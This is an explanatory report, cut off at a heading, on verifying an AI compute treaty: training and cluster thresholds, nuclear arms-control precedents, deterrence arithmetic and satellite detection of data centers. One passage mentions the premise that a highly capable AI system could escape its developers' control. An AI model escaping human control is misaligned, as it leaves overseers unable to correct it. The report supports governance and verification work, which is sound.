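# Verifying an AI compute treaty: what intelligence services can detect and which thresholds they can enforce

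## What an AI compute agreement would limit, and who would check it

An AI compute agreement is a proposed international treaty under which states would limit how much computing power anyone may use to build an artificial intelligence system, or may assemble in one place, without permission. Its advocates want to stop companies and governments from building systems too capable for people to control. They focus on computing power, or "compute", because it depends on physical equipment. The specialized chips come from a handful of manufacturers and are housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A hundred thousand chips are hard to buy, power and cool without anyone noticing, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. No such treaty is in force, but several groups have published proposals, including one written as treaty text with articles and paragraphs.

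Negotiators could set any compute limit, but whether it constrains anyone depends on which violations the other parties would notice. If a state could exceed the limit using equipment that foreign governments cannot reliably find, the limit rests on trust, and there is little of that between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect each of the two to assume that the other is hiding chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that favors halting the development of AI far smarter than humans, and their draft treaty is the most detailed so far. They aim to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes training it, so discovering a violation a month after training ends would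 be too late.

### Chips, clusters and two kinds of limit

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust these parameters using a large body of data. Developers begin with pre-training, which gives a model its general abilities, then adapt it to particular tasks in further runs called post-training. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference. All of this work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and AI chips are designed to do many such multiplications at once. A large training run needs thousands of these chips in a cluster, which is roughly a group connected closely enough to share one job.

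The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The speed of a chip or cluster is the number of operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses similar abbreviations for them. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOPS for speed, while many other authors use FLOPs for a total.

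AI chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than hobbyists spend but very little for a state.

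A training threshold limits the total FLOP that may go into one model. A capacity threshold limits the computing power that anyone may hold in one cluster without registration or permission. Checking a training total means knowing what a set of chips did over weeks or months, whereas an inspector can check capacity by counting equipment, and an outside observer can at least estimate it from the size of a building and its power supply. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the capacity threshold to make the training threshold harder to evade. If nobody may keep a large cluster outside monitoring, a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips becomes too slow to be practical.

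How slow is a matter of division. The time a run takes equals its total FLOP divided by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. Take a run of 10^24 FLOP:

- **16 H100s:** 16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 is about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The run takes about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years.
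- **10,000 H100s:** 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 is about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The run takes about 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or three days.

Other states would have plenty of time to discover a run that took five years and respond to it. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in three days, which leaves almost no time to respond, so other states would have to find the cluster before the run began.

The same arithmetic shows that some parts of the draft are weaker. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which their monitoring starts. That assumes full utilization; at 40% it would take about 18 days. The draft also bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, which the same 16 chips would reach in six months, a much smaller margin than five years. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The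 draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the official size of a run by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. But switching would still halve the time needed to reach the limit, from five years to two and a half.

### The limits in the published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement and finds that only four give numerical limits. The table below lists them, with speeds converted into H100e at peak performance.

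| Proposal | Training runs banned | Training runs that need approval, a license or registration | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Above 10^22 FLOP: prior approval and monitoring | Clusters above 16 H100e: allowed only in declared facilities, with registration and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, if read as a ban | 10^25 FLOP, if read as a trigger for "higher scrutiny" | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e), given only as an example |
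| Miotti and colleagues, as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP: license | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e); license above 10^17 (about 100 H100e) |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP: registration | Cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference (about 100,000 H100e); clusters of 10^18 (about 1,000 H100e) need extra verification and recurring permission |

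The MIRI draft sets strict procedures for training runs between its two limits, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run begins, the state must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit developers have already exceeded. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so no treaty could recall them. The draft limits post-training separately to stop people from substantially improving them. It allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

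Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 FLOP figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a strict limit. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, but the original passage gives 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes it as "an initial ceiling" that would trigger higher scrutiny. A ban is still a fair reading of the paper's purpose, since the whole paper is about a "pause button" that would block training beyond some critical level.

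The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from their 2025 plan *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI, the campaign group that published it, sets out the same licensing tier in a briefing for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The briefing would require a license to train a model above 10^25 FLOP and another to operate a data center or cloud service above 10^17 FLOP/s. Holders of the second license would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The briefing concerns national regulators and does not include the bans at 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s.

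*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), applies the 10^20 FLOP/s cap to inference instead, so that it limits how fast an AI may run, while other rules govern the number of chips in a building. For a single network running steadily, limiting inference speed is nearly the same as limiting the size of the cluster, because the network's inference rate is roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it. Aguirre also defines training compute broadly, to include data preparation and, where a small model learns from a larger model's output, the training of the larger model. The parties to a treaty would therefore need to agree on what to count for a numerical limit to mean much.

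Even allowing for such differences, the bans are a factor of a thousand apart. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would finish a 10^24 FLOP run in three days but need eight years for a 10^27 FLOP run. With 100,000 H100s, the larger run would take about ten months. A ban at 10^27 therefore mostly concerns very large installations, while one at 10^24 also covers clusters that are small by industry standards.

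Earlier proposals were no closer to one another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found training thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the 10^21 proposal in 2023. Domestic rules have used high thresholds for much milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

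The proposed limits vary widely because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the uncertainty calls for a low limit. They would rather regulate what a model can do, but no one can predict that with confidence before training, so they use compute as a proxy and describe their own numbers as guesses. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so any fixed limit would need regular revision. Whether states could enforce a limit at 10^24, or at 10^27, depends on the monitoring behind it.

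### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026 there is no compute treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international oversight of AI, but Scholefield and colleagues point out that many international efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The United States and China both signed the non-binding declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Leading companies have promised to restrict development where the risks are unacceptable, but ControlAI notes that those promises are also voluntary. A treaty like the MIRI draft would require far more of the United States and China, since they would at first be the only members of its governing council. The two governments reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear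 weapons. It did not limit chips or training, and it created no means of verification. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligent AI to accept a halt.

### Declarations, inspections and national technical means

If the two did agree, each would learn about the other's compliance in three main ways. The first is declarations, in which a state reports on itself. Under the MIRI draft, every party would have 120 days to find its clusters above 16 H100e, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, so that a state couldn't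 report working chips as broken and keep using them.

Inspections let outsiders compare the declaration with what is on the site. Routine inspections cover declared facilities. Challenge inspections cover any site that another party finds suspicious, whether or not it is on the register. In the MIRI draft, the governing council would approve challenge inspections by consensus, which appears to let the United States and China each block inspections on its own territory.

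National technical means, a term from nuclear arms control, are the tools a state uses to monitor another state without its cooperation. Scher and colleagues define the term to cover satellites, aircraft, thermal and other imagery, cyber operations and signals interception. Intelligence services would add human sources, and the draft protects whistleblowers and encourages them to come forward. A state can still use these methods when the other party refuses entry to inspectors or lies in its declaration, so the draft leaves the United States and China free to run their own verification alongside the common technical body.

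Scholefield and colleagues would instead give this work to an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The network would have the power to pause development. Aguirre wants a new agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Chips would automatically report their use to the new agency. These reports would still be a kind of declaration, though, and would cover only chips enrolled in the system.

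### Completeness and correctness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is correct if what it says is true. Under a compute agreement, that would mean a registered building holds the 20,000 chips listed for it and the chips are doing the permitted work. A declaration is complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. Inspectors with good access can largely verify correctness, because they know where to look. But they can count every chip in a declared hall without learning whether the state has left another hall off the list.

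A small gap in completeness can undo the agreement. Suppose a state owns a million H100e and declares 990,000 of them, and inspectors confirm every one. The declaration is entirely correct and 99% complete, but the missing 1% is a cluster of 10,000 that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They therefore reject a proposal to monitor only newly made chips, which assumes that newer and faster chips will soon dwarf the existing stock.

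Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide verification into three tasks. The first, keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, is largely a matter of correctness. Completeness requires the other two, which are making sure that newly made chips enter the monitored system and finding existing chips that a state has kept out of it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower, because it is the only task that starts without a known object to watch. Inspectors can begin checking entries as soon as the registers arrive on day 120, but judging what has been left off falls mainly to the other parties' intelligence services.

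## What makes a limit enforceable, and how nuclear treaties set theirs

No intelligence service can prove that a register of chips is complete. If it finds a hidden data center, it knows the register is incomplete, but if it finds nothing, the state may have complied or may have hidden the site well. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem with missiles and bombs. They considered a treaty good enough if the other side would detect any violation large enough to matter in time to respond.

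Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the best-known version of this standard during Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister, 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition in 1992 and added that monitoring should reveal patterns of marginal violations, even when they posed no immediate risk.

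Nitze's standard requires judgment as well as good instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes monitoring, the technical ability to observe, from verification, a judgment about whether that ability is adequate for security. Two experts can agree on what a satellite can detect and still disagree about whether that is enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for "early and reliable warning signs". "Early" means before a state gains any meaningful advantage from unauthorized development, and "reliable" means that a violation would very probably be detected.

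### Four quantities

Whether a limit is enforceable depends on how likely a violation is to be detected, how long detection takes compared with how long the violation takes to matter, how often false alarms occur, and the consequences of being caught.

The longer a violation lasts, the more likely monitors are to detect it. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of finding a particular hidden cluster. A cluster of 16 H100s needs five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which gives monitors a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding it before the run ends. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs only three days for the same run, so at the same yearly rate the chance is about 0.2%. In practice the larger cluster is easier to spot, and monitors could also find it during the months when its owners buy the chips and prepare a building.

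False alarms limit how closely one state can watch another. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that monitors can make a system more sensitive only while the number of false alarms stays acceptable. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a "high" probability of detection in nuclear material accounting meant 90% and a "low" one 20%, and inspectors usually kept the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less.

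Those rates work for bookkeeping at declared plants, but a search for hidden sites is harder. Suppose an intelligence service screens 5,000 large industrial buildings, one of which contains a forbidden cluster. Its method catches 90% of clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings. The service's list would contain about 250 wrongly flagged buildings and, probably, the real site. If it chose a building from the list at random and demanded an inspection, it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. A second method with the same error rates, and with errors independent of the first's, would cut the number of wrongly flagged buildings to about a dozen, but the chance of the real site staying on the list would fall from 90% to 81%.

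Even a fair count may not settle whether a state is cheating. The SIPRI chapter describes a scheme in which a state moves a permitted number of missile launchers among a larger number of shelters and opens some shelters at random for satellites to see. Suppose the treaty allows 200 launchers among 4,000 shelters, and the state opens 200 shelters. The other side should see about 10 launchers if the state complies and about 20 if it has secretly doubled its force. If the satellites show 14, the result is hard to interpret, because a compliant state would show 14 or more roughly one time in ten, and a state that had doubled its force would show 14 or fewer about as often. People who already trusted or suspected the state can therefore each find the count consistent with what they believed.

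Governments can act on a suspected treaty violation without evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the American-Soviet treaty of 1979, makes this point about the United States. But governments have often found it difficult to act. A paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Washington had failed since 1961 to respond effectively to Soviet violations, so Moscow kept the gains and suffered no offsetting losses.

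Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control for the Senate and the State Department, thinks much less was at stake. He reviewed the six INF Treaty violations listed in an official American report in 1993 and judged none of them militarily significant. In one, the Soviets had parked missiles for short periods just outside two sites where they were destroying them. By Nitze's standard, such violations called for correction rather than punishment, and the two sides usually agreed on how to correct them. The Heritage Foundation's argument matters more for violations that bring a large gain.

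### When cheating pays

A simple inequality connects the probability of detection with the cost of being caught. Let *p* be the chance that other states catch a violation in time to stop it. Let *C* be the cost to the violator if they do, and *G* its gain if they do not. A state that weighs only these expected costs and gains will comply when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *G* / (*G* + *C*).

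If an undetected violation would bring a state a gain of 10, in whatever units its government uses, and a detected one would bring a penalty of 30, a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 30 = 12 and the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the state complies. Any chance of detection above 25% would be enough. If the gain rises to 300 while the monitoring and penalty stay the same, the expected penalty is still 12 but the expected gain is 0.6 × 300 = 180, so the state cheats. To deter it, the other parties would need to raise the chance of detection above 91% or the penalty above 450.

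If other states discover a training run only after it has finished, the violator suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. It will then cheat whenever the gain is greater than the penalty, even if detection is certain, so *p* has to be the chance of being caught in time.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though the agency expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect violations. The inequality is still useful for comparing limits. If a tighter limit makes violations much harder to find, *p* falls, and negotiators need to know whether *G* falls as well.

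A strict limit that nobody can check can do harm, even if some states obey it. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* argues that a poorly verified agreement constrains the side that complies, and that this side may neglect other ways of protecting itself if it overestimates its monitoring. The think tank was campaigning against that treaty, but the point applies equally to AI. A government that believed a rival had stopped large training runs might spend less on defending itself against what those runs could produce.

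### Test bans and the limits of seismology

Negotiators left underground tests out of a nuclear test ban treaty because monitoring them was too unreliable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test may give them little more than a tremor, which seismologists could not always distinguish from an earthquake. Settling doubtful cases would require on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

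Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a technical calculation. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and inspections also created opportunities for spying. A rough calculation shows why scientists could not settle the choice between them. If 100 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have a 3% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious places, but how much better would depend on the quality of their seismic data and how cleverly the other side cheated.

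Opponents of a complete ban emphasized that a state could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the tremor. The effect was real, but estimates of its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the construction work and the other traces the project would leave. Opponents chose assumptions that made the trick look easy, while supporters of the ban stressed how hard it would be to carry out.

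The treaty the two countries signed that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, which both countries continued to carry out. Negotiators had limited the ban to tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, because a ban on underground tests would have required inspectors.

In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests by size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited explosions above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Large explosions are much easier to tell from earthquakes than small ones are, so the threshold avoided the hardest part of the 1963 problem. But each side now had to estimate the power of the other's explosions accurately enough to tell a legal test at 140 kilotons from an illegal one at 160.

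Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion, its yield *Y*, from the magnitude *m* of the tremor it causes, using a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log10(*Y*), where *b* is about 0.75 and *a* depends on the local geology. The hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs seismic waves more strongly than the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. A bomb tested in Kazakhstan therefore produced a larger magnitude at distant stations than the same bomb would have in Nevada. American analysts could calibrate the formula in Nevada because they knew their own bombs' yields, but to apply it to Soviet tests they had to correct for this difference, which they called the bias.

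Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small error in the bias correction causes a large error in the estimated yield. If the correction is too small by 0.2 units of magnitude, analysts overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like a violation of almost 280 kilotons.

Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes that the American government used too low a value for the bias and that the issue divided its agencies that year. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not think a Soviet violation of the treaty was likely. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it was. President Reagan sided with the second group and accused Moscow of a "likely" violation. Two geophysicists, Jack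 Evernden and Lynn Sykes, had calculated a higher value for the bias, which later proved correct.

In 1988 American scientists took their own equipment to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Their method, CORRTEX, uses a cable that runs down a hole close to the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists calculate the yield from how quickly the cable shortens, without relying on distant seismic stations. They could also use the result to check the seismic formula for the site. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the accusation in 1990. Hafemeister believes that officials had politicized the 1987 finding to relieve pressure on the United States to join Mikhail Gorbachev's proposed ban on all testing.

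Under the original treaty, the two sides would exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on past tests for calibration only after they ratified it, which took sixteen years. A new verification protocol in 1990 gave each side much more access. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site with a cable or record the tremor at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock around the explosion. The limit remained 150 kilotons, but close monitoring began at a third of that or less, so a state could not avoid monitoring by slightly understating a test's planned yield. The treaty entered into force that December.

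The new access improved the technical evidence and, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), changed American attitudes toward Soviet compliance. Van der Vink and Paine argue that progress toward a complete test ban was slow mainly because several American administrations were unwilling to consider giving up new weapon designs that needed testing, not because monitoring was poor. A government that says an AI limit is impossible to verify may similarly be objecting to the limit itself.

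### Counting what satellites could see

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with an agreement that relied on satellite photography for verification. A state can hide a missile from satellites by storing it in a warehouse or moving it at night, but a silo is a large hole that takes a long time to build and cannot be moved. The agreement therefore limited launchers (silos and the launch tubes on submarines) rather than the number of missiles a state could own.

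The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, but they never defined the term. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the 1985 book, explains that American officials did not want to list their more secret methods and feared that anything missing from a list would lose the treaty's protection. Moscow had at first called satellite photography a violation of international law but quietly dropped the objection in 1963, when it had begun to see the benefits of having such satellites itself.

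SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. Both countries could therefore add thousands of warheads without building another silo, and a satellite photograph of a silo could not show how many were inside. A ban on multiple warheads might have required inspections, but the American demand for them was partly a tactic. The chief American negotiator later wrote that President Nixon had told his team to insist on inspections if the Soviets proposed such a ban, and that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to agree.

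The START treaty of 1991 avoided the problem by using counting rules. Each type of missile was assigned a fixed number of warheads, based on how many it had carried in flight tests and how much weight it could lift. To check the total, an analyst counted the deployed missiles of each type and multiplied by the assigned number. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, says the United States could do this confidently with its national technical means, except for missiles on mobile launchers. For those, under both START and the INF Treaty, inspectors stationed permanently outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk counted the declared production, while intelligence services looked for secret production elsewhere.

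New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed ten warhead inspections a year, covering 2–3% of the force. Smith, who analyzed the treaty for the Senate Intelligence Committee, strongly opposed this approach and argues that even a perfect record of inspections could not show that the whole force complied. His argument underrates how well random sampling can detect large violations. If a tenth of the missiles secretly carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of them, and two years of inspections would raise that to 88%. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, a year of inspections would have about a 10% chance of finding one, but so small a violation would hardly change the military balance.

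Smith's concern about breakout is harder to answer. Breakout means openly or suddenly abandoning a limit after preparing to exceed it. Under New START, a missile able to carry many warheads could legally carry one, with the others stored nearby, so a country could comply fully until shortly before it exceeded the limit. Smith cites an estimate that loading the spares could have increased the number of warheads on Russia's missiles by a third.

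A compute agreement can likewise limit either capability or use. A capacity threshold would limit what a state's equipment could do, like the START rule, while a training threshold would limit what the owner actually does with it, like New START's limit. The breakout problem is much worse for AI if the training threshold is low. A declared data center with 100,000 H100s might spend years answering customers' questions under inspection. If its government then expelled the inspectors, the same chips could in principle complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours at 40% utilization. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take ten months, giving other states time to respond.

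### A threshold made from danger and time

The IAEA's inspection goals come closer than any of these treaties to a formula for setting a threshold. The agency begins with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It then estimates the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary factories, tested the process and made all the other parts of the bomb.

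Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The table lists the IAEA's 2022 significant quantities and conversion times, along with its 2001 detection goals for states where the agency had not ruled out secret nuclear activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
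| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure, unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The closer a material is to being usable in a weapon, the sooner the agency wants to know that some is missing, and the more often it inspects. It can tolerate a year's delay for low-enriched uranium because a state would need months to enrich it further. For weapon-ready metal, the agency aims to detect a loss within a month, but it assumes a state could shape the metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Even on the agency's own assumptions, it could discover the theft of a bomb's worth of metal after the components were made. The seven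 to ten days exclude transport and final assembly, which would give inspectors a little longer.

The agency also considers that a state might remove a significant quantity of material at once or take small amounts over many months, each too small to notice. Inspectors look for the first with frequent visits and for the second by checking whether the plant's accounts still balance over a longer period. Similarly, a limit on any single AI cluster would need some way to add up the work of many small ones.

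The same method could turn a training threshold into a significant quantity of chips. Negotiators would choose the total FLOP they consider dangerous and the time other states need to detect a hidden cluster and respond. Dividing the total by that time, and by the FLOP per second one chip achieves in practice, gives the largest cluster that could stay hidden for that long without exceeding the limit. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, this is about 80 H100s if states need a year to detect and respond, and about 960 if they need a month. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s corresponds to five years, so intelligence services could work slowly but would have to look for extremely small sites. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, all these chip counts would be a thousand times larger.

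### Where chips differ from warheads

A missile silo has one purpose, but a cluster of AI chips can answer customers' questions, carry out permitted research and train a forbidden model in the same month, without any change to the building. Scharre and Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say AI's countless nonmilitary applications distinguish it from missiles and landmines. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast silos with fermenters, the tanks in which a factory can grow beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley uses their comparison and puts AI clusters somewhere between the two. Clusters are visible because they are large and use a lot of power, but they are also part of ordinary industry. An undeclared silo was strong evidence of a violation, whereas a large unknown data center may be legal. Inspectors who look closely enough to find out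 may also learn commercial and military secrets, which gives states a reason to refuse inspections.

Chips are also far more numerous than missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty. Hafemeister recounts that in early 1990 the United States learned of 72 more prohibited missiles, which the Soviet Union had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect and had not declared. American intelligence found out only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. The undeclared missiles were about 4% of the total, and the treaty survived. If 4% of a stock of a million H100e went undeclared, that would be 40,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in under a day.

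The IAEA also has the advantage of monitoring a material whose properties do not change. The IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium were the same in 2022 as in 2001. A compute threshold, by contrast, has to come down as algorithms improve, and each reduction makes the forbidden activity smaller and harder to find. Daley adds that models can also gain new abilities after training by doing more computation when they answer a question.

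Diplomacy would have to move much faster for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules. Negotiating experience is also becoming scarcer. New START has expired without a successor, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament center VCDNP, warns that stalled negotiations may leave future negotiators less capable. Some preparation has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into claims that the United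 States and China could check.

Nuclear and AI treaties may differ most in what a successful cheater would gain. When two countries each have more than a thousand deployed warheads, a few dozen extra do not protect either from retaliation, so *G* is small and moderate monitoring can deter cheating. Daley points out that a lead in AI might become permanent if the leader could use its systems to stay ahead. A government that expected this would be like the state with a gain of 300, which would be deterred only by a 91% chance of timely detection. If it valued the lead at 50 times the penalty, the required chance would be 98%.

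How much a government would gain depends partly on what its leaders believe. If they think that a highly capable system would escape their control, as the MIRI draft assumes, then winning the race would not benefit them, and *G* may be small or even negative. Daley considers a less ambitious agreement for states that do not share this fear. They could continue to develop AI but would have to declare large training runs in advance, so that neither side could surprise the other. He thinks this could work only while neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting one.

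Probabilities above 90% are hard to reach with any one method. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several, so that one can catch what another misses. Five methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together have a 97% chance, provided that they failed independently. A careful violator would try to make them fail together. For example, it could put a data center underground and draw electricity directly from a power plant, which would make the site harder to find both in satellite images and in records of the public grid.

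## Finding data centers with satellites

Satellites are the natural first tool for finding undeclared compute because a government can photograph another country from orbit without its permission. AI data centers are also fairly easy to spot. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that they use an exceptional amount of power in a small volume because the chips must sit close together to exchange data quickly. Almost all of that power becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

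The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps an open catalog of large AI data centers. Its researchers use commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Most of the owners are not hiding anything, so the results show what a small team can do under favorable conditions.

### From a news story to a building

Epoch AI usually picks out candidate sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases before turning to satellite images. For example, its researchers learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and they read that some were in Madison County. In satellite images of the county, they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land with new buildings, whose design matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by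 accident, such as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park.

From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse: a large building with a flat, often white roof. Analysts tell the two apart by what surrounds them. Cooling units are boxes or towers with fans on top. Backup generators are long, thin boxes without fans, lined up in rows along the building. A substation, which takes power from the grid, is usually an open gray lot full of transformers and metal frames in the United States. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimeters to recognize these features, and better than 30 centimeters to make out the small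 fans on some chillers.

These signs vary by country. Chinese operators often house the substation in a building, and operators in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates may do the same. Some data centers draw power from a plant many kilometers away, and others stand next to a substation that supplies someone else.

Construction is easier to follow than operation. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten meters across. These are too coarse to show a cooling fan, but new ones arrive often enough to date the clearing of the land and the completion of each roof. Analysts can buy a sharper image once there is equipment to count. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show the floor layout, which gives a rough idea of how many computers the hall will hold.

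The largest data centers take long enough to build that other states get considerable warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that reaching one gigawatt of power takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. A small cluster installed in an existing building would give no such warning.

### From fans to chips

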